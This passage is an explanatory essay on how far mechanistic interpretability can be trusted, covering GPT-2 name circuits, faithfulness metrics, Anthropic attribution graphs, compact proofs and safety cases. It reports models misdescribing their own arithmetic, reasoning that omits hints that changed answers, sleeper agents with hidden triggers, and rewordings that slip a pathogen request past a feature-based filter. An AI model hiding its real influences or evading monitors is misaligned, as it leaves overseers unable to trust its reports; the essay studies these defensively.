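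Oh and Jin describe a 2021 study in which Alex DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on images they had not seen. Maps of the influential parts of each image correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the image's edges and on the markers that label left and right. When the researchers swapped a marker between a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers indicated the source and therefore the likely diagnosis. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanations were faithful, but only someone who knew about X-rays could tell that the markers were not signs of disease.

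The difficulty would remain even if a model were right about every possible patient, as Oh and Jin imagine. Another model could be right about every patient by a different method, just as the Clock and Pizza algorithms agree on every sum. A scientist with a faithful explanation of one model would have equally good evidence whether or not that model works the way the disease does. If she concludes that it does and happens to be right, Oh and Jin say she is right by luck and so lacks knowledge of how the disease works. Kvanvig, who thinks that understanding tolerates luck, might still say that she understands the disease.

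Scientists can avoid some false leads by building what they already know about causes into the model. Oh and Jin reply that the scientists have then supplied those causes themselves rather than discovered them by explaining the model. But they accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis worth testing, provided that other evidence or established theory supports taking it seriously.

Sometimes more data of the same kind can't provide the test. Suppose that in every hospital the researchers can reach, technicians position sick patients differently from healthy ones for X-rays. A network that recognises the position will then make the same predictions as one that recognises the disease, however many patients the researchers add. To tell the two networks apart, they need an X-ray of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position. They could add signs of disease to a healthy patient's X-ray,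 or find a ward where staff position everyone the same way. Either method requires prior knowledge of the disease or the ward, which they can't get from the network.

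## How much of a language model's behaviour do mechanistic explanations get right?

Oh and Jin's argument starts from a faithful explanation of a model, but for a large language model, researchers first have to find out how faithful their explanation is. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next *token* of a text, which is a word or part of a word. Nanda and colleagues could check their account of modular addition on all 12,769 questions, but nobody can check an account of a language model on every text it might receive. Researchers therefore choose one task, or even one sentence, and propose an account of how the model handles it. Then they interfere with the model to see whether the account predicts what happens.

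### Mary and John

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences with the right name. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The two scores differed by 3.56 on average. A difference in scores corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so the right name was typically about 35 times as likely as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35).

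The model doesn't always continue with a name. It gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, which leaves plenty for words such as "the". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on this task is only about 80%, perhaps because it counts any other next word as a mistake. Wang and colleagues wanted to explain only why the model prefers Mary to John.

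GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains a block of ordinary neurons and 12 *attention heads*, which move information from one word to another. The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe uses 26 of the 144 heads. *Duplicate token heads* detect that "John" has occurred before. *S-inhibition heads* use this information to make the *name mover heads* attend less to "John", the subject of the sentence. The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

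Wang and colleagues tested these roles separately. For example, they worked out what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. To test this, the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, but they used the circuit to work out where to look.

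### What a score of 87% measures

To measure the circuit's faithfulness, Wang and colleagues switched off every head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three different names. The average keeps the information that a name should come next but loses which name occurred twice. With only the circuit working normally, the difference between the two scores fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87% of the model's performance and makes "Mary" about 22 times as likely as "John".

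A circuit can score well on this test and still leave out parts that matter. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers, they expected the model to fail, but the difference in scores fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these *backup name mover heads* to their circuit. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backups or two heads that push against the right answer. The simpler circuit was more faithful, coming within 0.1 of the whole model's score, while the full circuit came within 0.46. But it was less complete, and much worse at predicting what would happen when they removed heads from the model.

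The full circuit has gaps too. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. The results were similar when they removed heads at random or one type at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found some for which the results differed by up to 3.09, nearly the whole effect they were trying to explain. Their account also explains almost nothing about the neurons, although the model can't do the task if we switch off every block of neurons after the first.

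### The score depends on the test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the same circuit while varying the method. They kept Wang and colleagues' measure, the circuit's difference in scores as a percentage of the model's.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Cut connections outside the circuit instead of switching off whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
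| Replace outputs with those from another sentence instead of an average | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Switch parts off at every word instead of only where the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more sentences to work out the average output | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each sentence and then average the percentages | Higher |

A score above 100% means the circuit's output favours the right name more strongly than the whole model's does. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections, which makes cutting connections the test that best fits that description.

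The order of calculation, in the last row of the table, can hide large errors. Suppose the model favours the right name by 4 in one sentence and by 1 in another, while the circuit favours it by 3 and 2. If we average the differences first, as Wang and colleagues did, both averages are 2.5 and the circuit scores 100%. If we work out each percentage first, we get 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. The circuit is wrong about both sentences, but the errors cancel when we average the differences first.

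Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit's scores also vary widely between sentences. The middle half of the scores could span up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. The researchers found similar problems with two other published circuits.

Tests disagree partly because they measure different things. Replacing each output with its average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so this tests for the parts that choose between Mary and John. Setting each output to zero removes that information too, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. As with Strevens's difference-makers, which parts belong in the explanation depends on how we describe the outcome.

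Miller and colleagues show that whether a connection belongs to a circuit can depend on the test. They use a tiny network whose program they know. At each letter in a text, it gives the proportion of letters so far that were "x". One connection carries each letter's position. If we replace the values on this connection with values from another text, nothing changes, because the third letter is in third place in every text. If we set them to zero, the network fails, so the connection belongs to the circuit only on this second test. Earlier researchers had judged three automatic search methods against the circuit from the wrong test and found them imperfect. When Miller and colleagues matched the test to the method, all three found the circuit perfectly.

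None of this refutes the account of how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". The tests of individual heads still support it, and so does the failure it helped to uncover. But 87% is the result of one test, not the proportion of the model's method that Wang and colleagues got right. A reader needs to know which test it was before comparing the result with any other figure.

### A more readable stand-in

A single neuron or attention head in a language model often does many unrelated jobs, so a diagram of them can be hard to read. To get around this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built a more readable copy of a model (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). They trained a large set of new units, called *features*, to reproduce the outputs of the model's neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas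 or words that rhyme with "it". Replacing the neurons with these features gives a *replacement model*.

The researchers made replacement models for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They reported several measures of accuracy.

| What Ameisen and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|
| How often the replacement for the 18-layer model predicts the same next token as the original | 50% of test texts |
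| Average error in reproducing the neurons' outputs | About 11.5% for the 18-layer model, 21.7% for Haiku |
| Correlation between a feature's influence on other features in the diagrams and the effect of removing it | 0.72, over 20 texts |
| Match between the direction of a disturbance's effects in the two models, one layer later (1 is perfect) | About 0.8 |

The 50% comes from a fairly hard test, because the researchers used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a stand-in that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original.

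They therefore correct the replacement for each text they study. They calculate its errors at every step and add the missing amounts back as *error nodes*. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original for that text. This is like correcting LIME's score of 1.04 for Nadia's loan application by adding −0.04. The total is now exactly right for Nadia, but we have learned nothing new about how the bank's model works.

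The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how the active features affect one another and the output. An error node affects other nodes, but the graph doesn't show what caused it. Error nodes are useful mainly for showing how much is missing. The full graphs are too large to read, so the researchers usually remove about nine tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and a version with 55 nodes had 0.70.

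### From Dallas to Sacramento

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, though the model could also have memorised a direct connection between Dallas and Austin. To test the path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the step through Texas is real, since a memorised connection alone would give no reason to expect the change.

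But Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples because they worked. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried. Even in those cases, they say they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The quarter reflects their own judgement of when they had learned something, while the 50% and the 87% measure agreement on chosen tests, so we can't multiply them to find how much of a language model researchers understand.

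The tests on the original model also provide less support than they seem to. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, and B activating C. Because of how the researchers carry out these tests, suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, so only the effects on C and the final answer provide much evidence. To change the answer, they often had to push features well below zero, which suggests that the features capture only part of the mechanism. The predicted effects match the actual ones fairly well one layer later, but the errors build up over further layers. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

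The graph sometimes misses the interesting part of the computation. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, but not why the model picked that word. The reason probably lies in the attention heads, which connect the second "Aunt" with the word that followed the first. The graph can't show this because it takes the attention patterns as given. Wang and colleagues' circuit, by contrast, describes the attention heads but leaves out the neurons.

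In another case, a user scrambled the spelling in a request to write malware, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

### 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues' graph for a simple sum shows Claude 3.5 Haiku using several paths at once. Some features estimate the answer at around 92. Others respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and favour answers ending in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

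When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as we would expect if it now added 9 to 9 to get the last digit and kept its estimate of the size of the sum. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have produced 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The account gets the general pattern right but not every detail.

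When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method gives the right answer to every sum, but it doesn't fit what the researchers found inside the model. If the model worked this way, disturbing the last digits should also disturb the carry, and so the tens. But when the researchers disturbed the last digits, the features for the size of the answer were mostly unaffected. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and nothing in its training required the explanation to match its own calculations.

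Researchers can misdescribe the model too. Ameisen and colleagues first labelled features by looking at texts in which they were active, and they thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5" when it meant "6 + 9". The wrong label implies that the feature is also active for 7 + 8. The researchers could discover the mistake because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can run every harmful request, and the labels for features that respond to such requests are also much vaguer. Even a label such as "say 'during'" can be too general. The researchers wrote twelve texts that the model completed with "during", and no single feature was active in all of them.

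### More than one explanation can fit

Several explanations might pass even careful tests. One example is a small network with two neurons that has to detect when exactly one of two switches is on.

| Switches on | Neuron A | Neuron B | Output (3A − 4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Two accounts of the neurons' roles fit every possible input. In the first, A detects "at least one switch is on", B detects "both are on", and the output means "at least one but not both". The second swaps the roles of A and B. A detects "both" if only a value of 2 counts as a "yes" from A, and B detects "at least one" if 0.5 already counts as a "yes" from B.

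In this case we can settle the matter by intervening. If one switch is on and we set A to zero, the output falls to −2, so it no longer indicates that exactly one switch is on. The first account predicts this, because on that account A now means that no switch is on. The second account predicts no change, because on that account A already meant "not both" before we intervened.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that interventions don't always single out one explanation of a network's behaviour. They trained small networks on simple logical tasks so that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed tests of whether they matched the network's causal structure, and one algorithm could match different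 parts of the same network.

These were tiny networks, and researchers can intervene on a large model in many more ways. But a large model also has far more possible explanations, and nobody can list them all. The simplest response is to demand more kinds of evidence, and Méloux and colleagues mention an approach that checks each explanation against several criteria. The competing explanations might also be different descriptions of the same process, as with the Clock and the Pizza. Something similar may be true of addition in language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how these models represent numbers and found patterns consistent with the Clock. Ameisen and colleagues think the features they found are roughly high- and low-precision versions of that method, although some don't fit it.

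### The dead salmon

Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found what looked like brain activity. They had tested thousands of places without accounting for those that would appear active by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because its methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

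*Sparse autoencoders*, for example, split a network's activity into features, much as Anthropic's method does. Researchers often score these features automatically by how well a short description predicts when each one is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores fail to separate trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most other language models, from transformers with random weights. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature is something the model has learned to use.

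The descriptions may be true. A network with random weights still responds differently to different words, so one of its features might really be active whenever the word "Tuesday" appears. But it would be a mistake to conclude that training had taught the network something about Tuesdays. Researchers can check for this mistake by applying the same method to an untrained network and comparing the results. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a related check, comparing the autoencoders themselves with random baselines.

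*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating every explanation as a statistical claim about causes. A standard correction could fix the problem in the salmon study, but the paper argues that the problem in interpretability is deeper, because even a complete record of a network's activity may fit more than one explanation.

The Dallas experiment is much less open to this objection than a score for readable labels. A random network wouldn't have answered "Austin", and replacing features at random would be very unlikely to produce "Sacramento". But the objection applies to diagrams that nobody has tested this way, however convincing their labels look.

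### What a model could put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for the part of a model's activity that the model could readily put into words. They used the *Jacobian lens*, named after the mathematical table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. They argue that the model can report what the lens finds, keep it active on request, and use it in the intermediate steps of its reasoning.

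Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with the human brain, where we are aware of a plan to go shopping but not of the circuits that adjust our posture. If Gurnee and colleagues are right, some of what a model computes never becomes available for it to describe. This might be why Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the wrong account of its addition, but we can't assume so without applying the lens to that case. The lens would also leave out a good deal by design, so a researcher who found nothing suspicious with it couldn't rule out suspicious computation elsewhere in the model.

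Anthropic published invited responses from outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the work, contributed *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). Hugging Face's *J-Space* applies the lens to a small example on an open model and concludes that the research does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

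Whether Claude is conscious is a separate matter from whether the lens describes its reasoning correctly. A small example on another model can show that the technique works outside Anthropic, but it can't confirm the results for Claude. Outsiders need Anthropic's help to repeat the experiments on Claude, because the company doesn't publish Claude's weights.

### Omission, approximation and wrong mechanism

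These explanations contain three kinds of error. An *omission* leaves out something the model does. An *approximation* includes it but gets its size or details slightly wrong. A *wrong mechanism* attributes the model's answer to steps the model doesn't take. The philosophical case for tolerating falsehood applies very differently to these three kinds.

Omissions are often the easiest to defend, since both Elgin and Strevens accept explanations that leave out what makes no difference. When all of GPT-2 small's heads are working, the backup name movers make little difference to why it predicts "Mary". But if an engineer switches off the name movers to stop the model from copying names, the backups will take over, and a circuit that omits them would have led her to expect success. Error nodes are harder to defend, because they often stand for things that did affect the output. They do show that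 something is missing, which the simpler circuit for names did not, even though it scored well.

Approximations are the most like the ideal gas law. Potochnik and Elgin would accept them if they are accurate enough for the purpose and the user knows roughly where they fail. A replacement model that predicts effects well one layer later may be good enough for checking a single step, even if its predictions ten layers later are useless. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over physicists because they can run the original model on any text they think of trying and measure the error directly, as Ameisen and colleagues did. But they can't tell from the average error how large the error will be for the next text, and Miller and colleagues showed how misleading an average can be.

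The case for tolerance is much weaker when the mechanism is wrong. The physicist knows that molecules have a size, and she can put it back into her equations when it matters. Someone who believes that Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the 1 when it adds doesn't know this is false, so she can't tell which of her answers to what-if questions to distrust. On Kvanvig's view, her false belief is central to her account and rules out understanding how the model adds. Strevens would agree that she lacks understanding, because the steps of a calculation are what make a difference to how it works.

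Fleisher might reply that an explanation can give understanding without following the same algorithm as the model. That is true if we only want to know which answers the model gives, which the school method predicts very well, but mechanistic explanations are supposed to tell us how the model gets them. Elgin's defence of Copernicus is the most generous available, since it allows for an account whose central claims are false, provided the account responds to evidence. It could cover Chughtai and colleagues' account of group operations, which led to better ones, but not the school method, which evidence from inside the model already contradicts.

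Researchers can't always tell which kind of error they have made. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". A version of their method with separate features for each layer shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then strengthening each other over several layers. The usual method combines these steps into one. If the original model really works through the longer chain, the shorter graph may be a harmless summary for someone who wants to know how the model gets from the city to the country, but it describes the wrong mechanism for someone who wants to interrupt the process halfway, because it leaves out the intermediate steps.

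Méloux and colleagues' results add a further difficulty, since calling a mechanism wrong assumes that we could identify the right one. If several algorithms pass every possible test, researchers have no good reason to call any one of them the model's method. They can still claim whatever those algorithms have in common. For the sum of 36 and 59, the common part might be only that the model works out the last digit and the rough size separately and then combines them. That is less than a full algorithm, but it rules out the explanation the model gave.

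## When does explaining an AI model require knowledge as well as understanding?

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to answer patients' questions about medicines, and the model's engineers have a simplified and partly wrong account of how it works. They can use the account to find a fault, repair it, predict what the model will do in new conditions, or assure the hospital that the model won't, for example, recommend a dangerous dose.

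An error in the account does least harm when the engineers are looking for faults. If the account suggests that the model confuses two drugs with similar names, they can ask the model about both, and if the suggestion is wrong, they lose an afternoon. Repair takes more accuracy because they have to know which part to change, though if they change the wrong one, they will usually see the repair fail when they run the model again. Predictions about new conditions, such as a children's ward, are harder to check in advance, but the engineers can compare them with the model's first few hundred answers there. A rough prediction may be good enough if they know how rough it is.

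An assurance is different because the hospital will rely on it instead of checking, and the first sign that it is false may be a poisoned patient. So the engineers have to know that the assurance is true. They could make a weaker claim, for example that the model recommends a dangerous dose less than once in a million answers, but they would have to know that too. Their account of the model can still contain idealizations, as long as the claim they base on it is true.

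### One answer in ten thousand

Suppose the engineers' account is right about 99.9% of the model's answers, and the model recommends a dangerous dose in one answer in 10,000. In a million answers, the account is wrong about 1,000, and 100 are dangerous. All 100 could be among the 1,000. If the engineers improve the account until it is right about 99.99% of answers, it will be wrong about only 100, but those could be exactly the dangerous ones the hospital is worried about. This is true of the simple account "the model always recommends a safe dose." At 99.999%, an account is wrong about only 10 answers, so it must be right about at least 90 of the dangerous ones.

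Suppose also that a few neurons cause the dangerous answers, but only when a patient mentions a rare combination of drugs. Switching these neurons off would change one answer in 10,000, far too small a change to show up in an average faithfulness score. By Strevens's test, the neurons make a difference to the dangerous answers but not to why the model *usually* recommends a safe dose, so a good explanation of its usual behaviour can leave them out.

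The engineers could test the model without explaining it. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, they need about 30,000 randomly chosen questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. If one in a million is dangerous, they need about three million. These figures assume that the test questions resemble the ones patients will ask. If the test omits the rare combination of drugs, adding more questions of the same kind won't show how the model responds to it.

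### Turning an explanation into a proof

Researchers can know what a small network will answer, without understanding it, by trying every possible input. But GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. To guarantee anything about its answers to all of them, researchers have to draw conclusions about many texts at once, which requires understanding something about the model.

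Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed how this could work in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has a single attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number smaller by one. Nearly all the attention therefore goes to the largest number, which the head copies to the output.

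A *compact proof* uses an explanation of how a model works to guarantee that the model gets at least a certain proportion of inputs right, with less calculation than running the model on every input. Where the explanation doesn't cover something, researchers assume the worst case. This is much stricter than the usual test of a circuit, in which they replace the unexplained parts of the model with their average outputs.

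One possible input is 40, 12, 7, 25. Attention blends the contributions of the numbers in the input, so if the model outputs 40 for both 40, 12, 12, 25 and 40, 7, 7, 25, it will also output 40 for the original input. The full argument includes a few more variants. Gross and colleagues therefore only had to check inputs with at most three different numbers. They shortened the proof further by grouping all numbers well below the largest and assuming that the input contained whichever of them interfered most with the correct answer.

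| Method of proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages from variation | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows show how understanding can improve a guarantee without making the proof longer. Suppose two effects depend on the same number. When the number is high, the first effect is 10 and the second is 0, and when it is low, these values are reversed. Other details can raise or lower the second effect by 1, so the total is never below 9. But a researcher who takes the worst case of each effect separately gets 0 − 1 = −1, because she has assumed that the number is low for the first effect and high for the second. If she knows that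 the second effect depends mainly on this number, she can add its average at each value of the number to the first effect, which gives 10 both times, and then subtract 1 for the other details to get 9.

Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees for models that fitted the explanation more closely. All the guarantees in the table are true, including the weak ones. The models do get at least 70% of inputs right, but someone who knew only that would have little reason to trust them.

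The explanation also has a rare exception. The models don't reliably copy numbers below about 7, which matters only when all four numbers are that small. Such inputs make up roughly 0.01% of the total, about as common as the dangerous doses. A researcher who reports averages can overlook them, but one who wants a guarantee has to check them or count them as failures.

### A false model with a known error

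Wu and colleagues used the same approach on the networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. From their explanation they built an idealized network that follows it exactly, which no real network does. They calculated how far the real network's scores could be from the idealized ones. If the idealized network scores the right answer 5 points above any other, and the differences between the two networks can reduce that lead by at most 3 points, the real network must also give the right answer. If the differences could reduce it by 6, the proof guarantees nothing about that input.

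For 45 of Wu and colleagues' 100 networks, this method guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. For about half, it guaranteed nothing. These failed proofs helped them discover what they had not understood. When they inspected those networks, they found that many didn't fit the explanation, for example because some of the expected neurons were missing.

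Elgin and her opponents could both welcome this method. The idealized network is a useful falsehood, because its symmetry lets the researchers check it in a single run. They still come to know a truth about the real network. Nawar wanted scientists to say "approximately" where an idealized law is inexact, and here the researchers can calculate how inexact their account is. They need to show only that the error is too small to change the answer, not that it is small in general.

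Wu and colleagues also tried to build proofs from Stander and colleagues' coset explanation, and got a guarantee of 0% for every network. They warn that this isn't strong evidence against the explanation, because the way they turned it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. A good guarantee strongly supports an explanation, but a poor one is weak evidence against it. For interventions, they found that a poor result is strong evidence against an explanation, while a good result is weak evidence for it.

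In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the method to the neurons of the Pizza network, one of the addition networks. Earlier researchers had understood these neurons only by trying every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues found that each neuron in effect works out the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the rectangles together approximate the total area, which gives the score. This let them put an upper limit on the neurons' error without running all 3,481 sums. They argue that leaving any part of a network unexplained makes it harder to detect unusual behaviour or give strong guarantees.

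### Why the proofs don't yet scale

Worst-case assumptions lead to very loose error bounds in a deep network. Suppose each layer can at most double the error it receives, and adds an error of 0.01. After 12 layers, the researchers can guarantee only that the total error is below 41. The errors may mostly cancel out in practice, but unless the researchers understand why, their guarantee has to allow for errors that don't cancel. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their one-layer models. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

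*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate the proofs, which researchers have had to write by hand for each task. It starts from a *crosscoder*, which describes all the layers of a model with a single set of readable features. For a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful limits on the error within single blocks of neurons, but not for the whole model. The paper concludes that the method isn't yet practical for large models.

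Other researchers want guarantees for the circuits themselves. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a way to find circuits that provably behave as described over a whole range of inputs, but it depends on verification software that can't yet handle the most advanced models. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose borrowing physicists' methods for working out which small-scale details can safely be ignored. The hospital's engineers need to know this about their neurons, but the proposal is so far only a research programme. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call compact proofs a gold standard for judging explanations, and list applying them to much larger models as an open problem.

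### Certifying a circuit by experiment

Researchers can also settle for a small, known risk of error. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. They consider all the mechanisms that would make the claim false and find the one hardest to tell apart from the real one. If an average intervention provides an amount of evidence D against this rival, and researchers accept a risk of error α, they need at least log(1/α)/D interventions on average. For a 5% risk and a D of 0.01, the minimum is about 300. If D is zero, no number of interventions can establish the claim.

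In one of their tests, a model has to complete a sentence with "Mary" or "John". They copy the activity of a few attention heads from one sentence into another and see whether the answer changes to match. Changing the answer reliably takes three heads in GPT-2 small, but two in each of five models with the same design that differ from one another only in their random starting weights, although all six models do the task about equally well. In seven larger models, with up to 7.6 billion weights, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, as well as a claim about how a model refuses requests.

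This method comes close to meeting philosophers' requirement that knowledge not be true merely by luck. Someone who follows it has at most a 5% chance of asserting a false claim, whatever the real mechanism is. But the claims about circuits concern success rates. If researchers certify that three heads carry the answer more than 95% of the time, the heads could still fail in up to one case in 20. The hospital would learn how the model usually works but could still know nothing about how it handles the rare combination of drugs.

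### What a model writes about its reasons

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is much easier than tracing a circuit. Researchers test whether this reasoning is a good explanation by adding a hint to the question. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, the hint is a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer, always a different one from the answer the model gave without the hint. If the model switches to the professor's answer, the hint was probably a difference-maker. The model may nevertheless justify its new answer using only arguments about the subject, without mentioning the professor. Anyone who believes this reasoning will name the wrong difference-maker, and will wrongly expect the model to have given the same answer if the professor had favoured another option.

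Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with hints in 2025. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), both models often left out what had influenced them, disclosing it as little as 25% of the time for some types of hint. The paper also compares the reasoning that models write before answering with the answers themselves. In a keyword search, 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. So a patient who sees only the answer is much less likely to learn about the hint than an engineer who can read the reasoning.

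*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* claims in its subtitle that such reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible, since a text can leave out one influence and still describe steps the model relied on. A keyword search can also wrongly suggest that a hint mattered, because a model may mention one that had no effect on its reasoning. Researchers also test reasoning by cutting it short or inserting a mistake to see whether the answer changes.

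*Lie to Me* (2026) describes research that separates faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is roughly how well an observer can use a model's reasoning to notice what matters about its behaviour. Reasoning that leaves out a key factor can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

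Written reasoning can still help the hospital's engineers find faults. If the model writes that it has confused two drugs, they can check whether it did. But they can't conclude that nothing is wrong just because it writes nothing suspicious.

### Evidence in system cards and safety cases

Developers publish much of their evidence about a model's safety in *system cards*, which describe the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers could use evidence from interpretability in either, but their conclusions have to match what that evidence can establish.

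The evidence in OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra comes from tests, attempts to break the safeguards, and monitoring of what the model writes and does. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks, for example, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview cites no findings about the model's internal computations, though OpenAI says it is important to develop ways of auditing models beyond reading their reasoning.

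The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol helps someone choosing between the two models, but it is a claim about how often something happens. If a model misbehaves in one task in a million, there is about a 95% chance that it won't misbehave in any of 54,000 tasks.

Interpretability could in principle do better, because researchers might find the cause of a rare behaviour without waiting for it to happen. Researchers have trained *sleeper agents*, models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports early signs that the way these models' features interact could help to identify them. Evidence of this kind could justify delaying a model's release. But researchers who look for a hidden trigger and find none can assure others that there isn't one only if they know their method would have found it.

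### The filter and the pharmacist

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) describe how partial understanding can create false confidence. They imagine an auditor who blocks a request because the model's active features indicate that someone wants to grow a pathogen. After a slight rewording, the same request activates features about workplace culture, and the auditor lets it through. Researchers usually check how well such features match the model only on ordinary text.

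Ladner and Althoff searched for harmful-looking changes of this kind in five families of models. They compared the 20 most active features before and after changing the wording. In the layers where the features changed most, replacing one word with a synonym preserved roughly 8 to 16 of the 20, depending on the model and the type of feature. When another language model reworded the whole sentence, only about 2 to 11 remained. Some of these differences may reflect real changes in the model rather than errors in the features, since GPT-2 itself predicted a different next word after 21% of the single-word changes. They also calculated guaranteed limits on the features' error, and used special training to reduce the limit for one layer of GPT-2 by about 90%. But they could guarantee that the features would stay the same for only two or three of the 20, and could verify only one layer at a time.

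Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation gives only an illusion of understanding. People overestimate how well they understand zips and helicopters, and an engineer with a neatly labelled diagram of a model may overestimate their understanding of the model in the same way.

Partial understanding is still worth using before anyone can prove that it is complete. Suppose the hospital's engineers build a filter that reads the model's features and catches 90% of the dangerous doses. The number reaching patients would fall from 100 to 10 per million answers, which is a great improvement if the hospital had no other protection.

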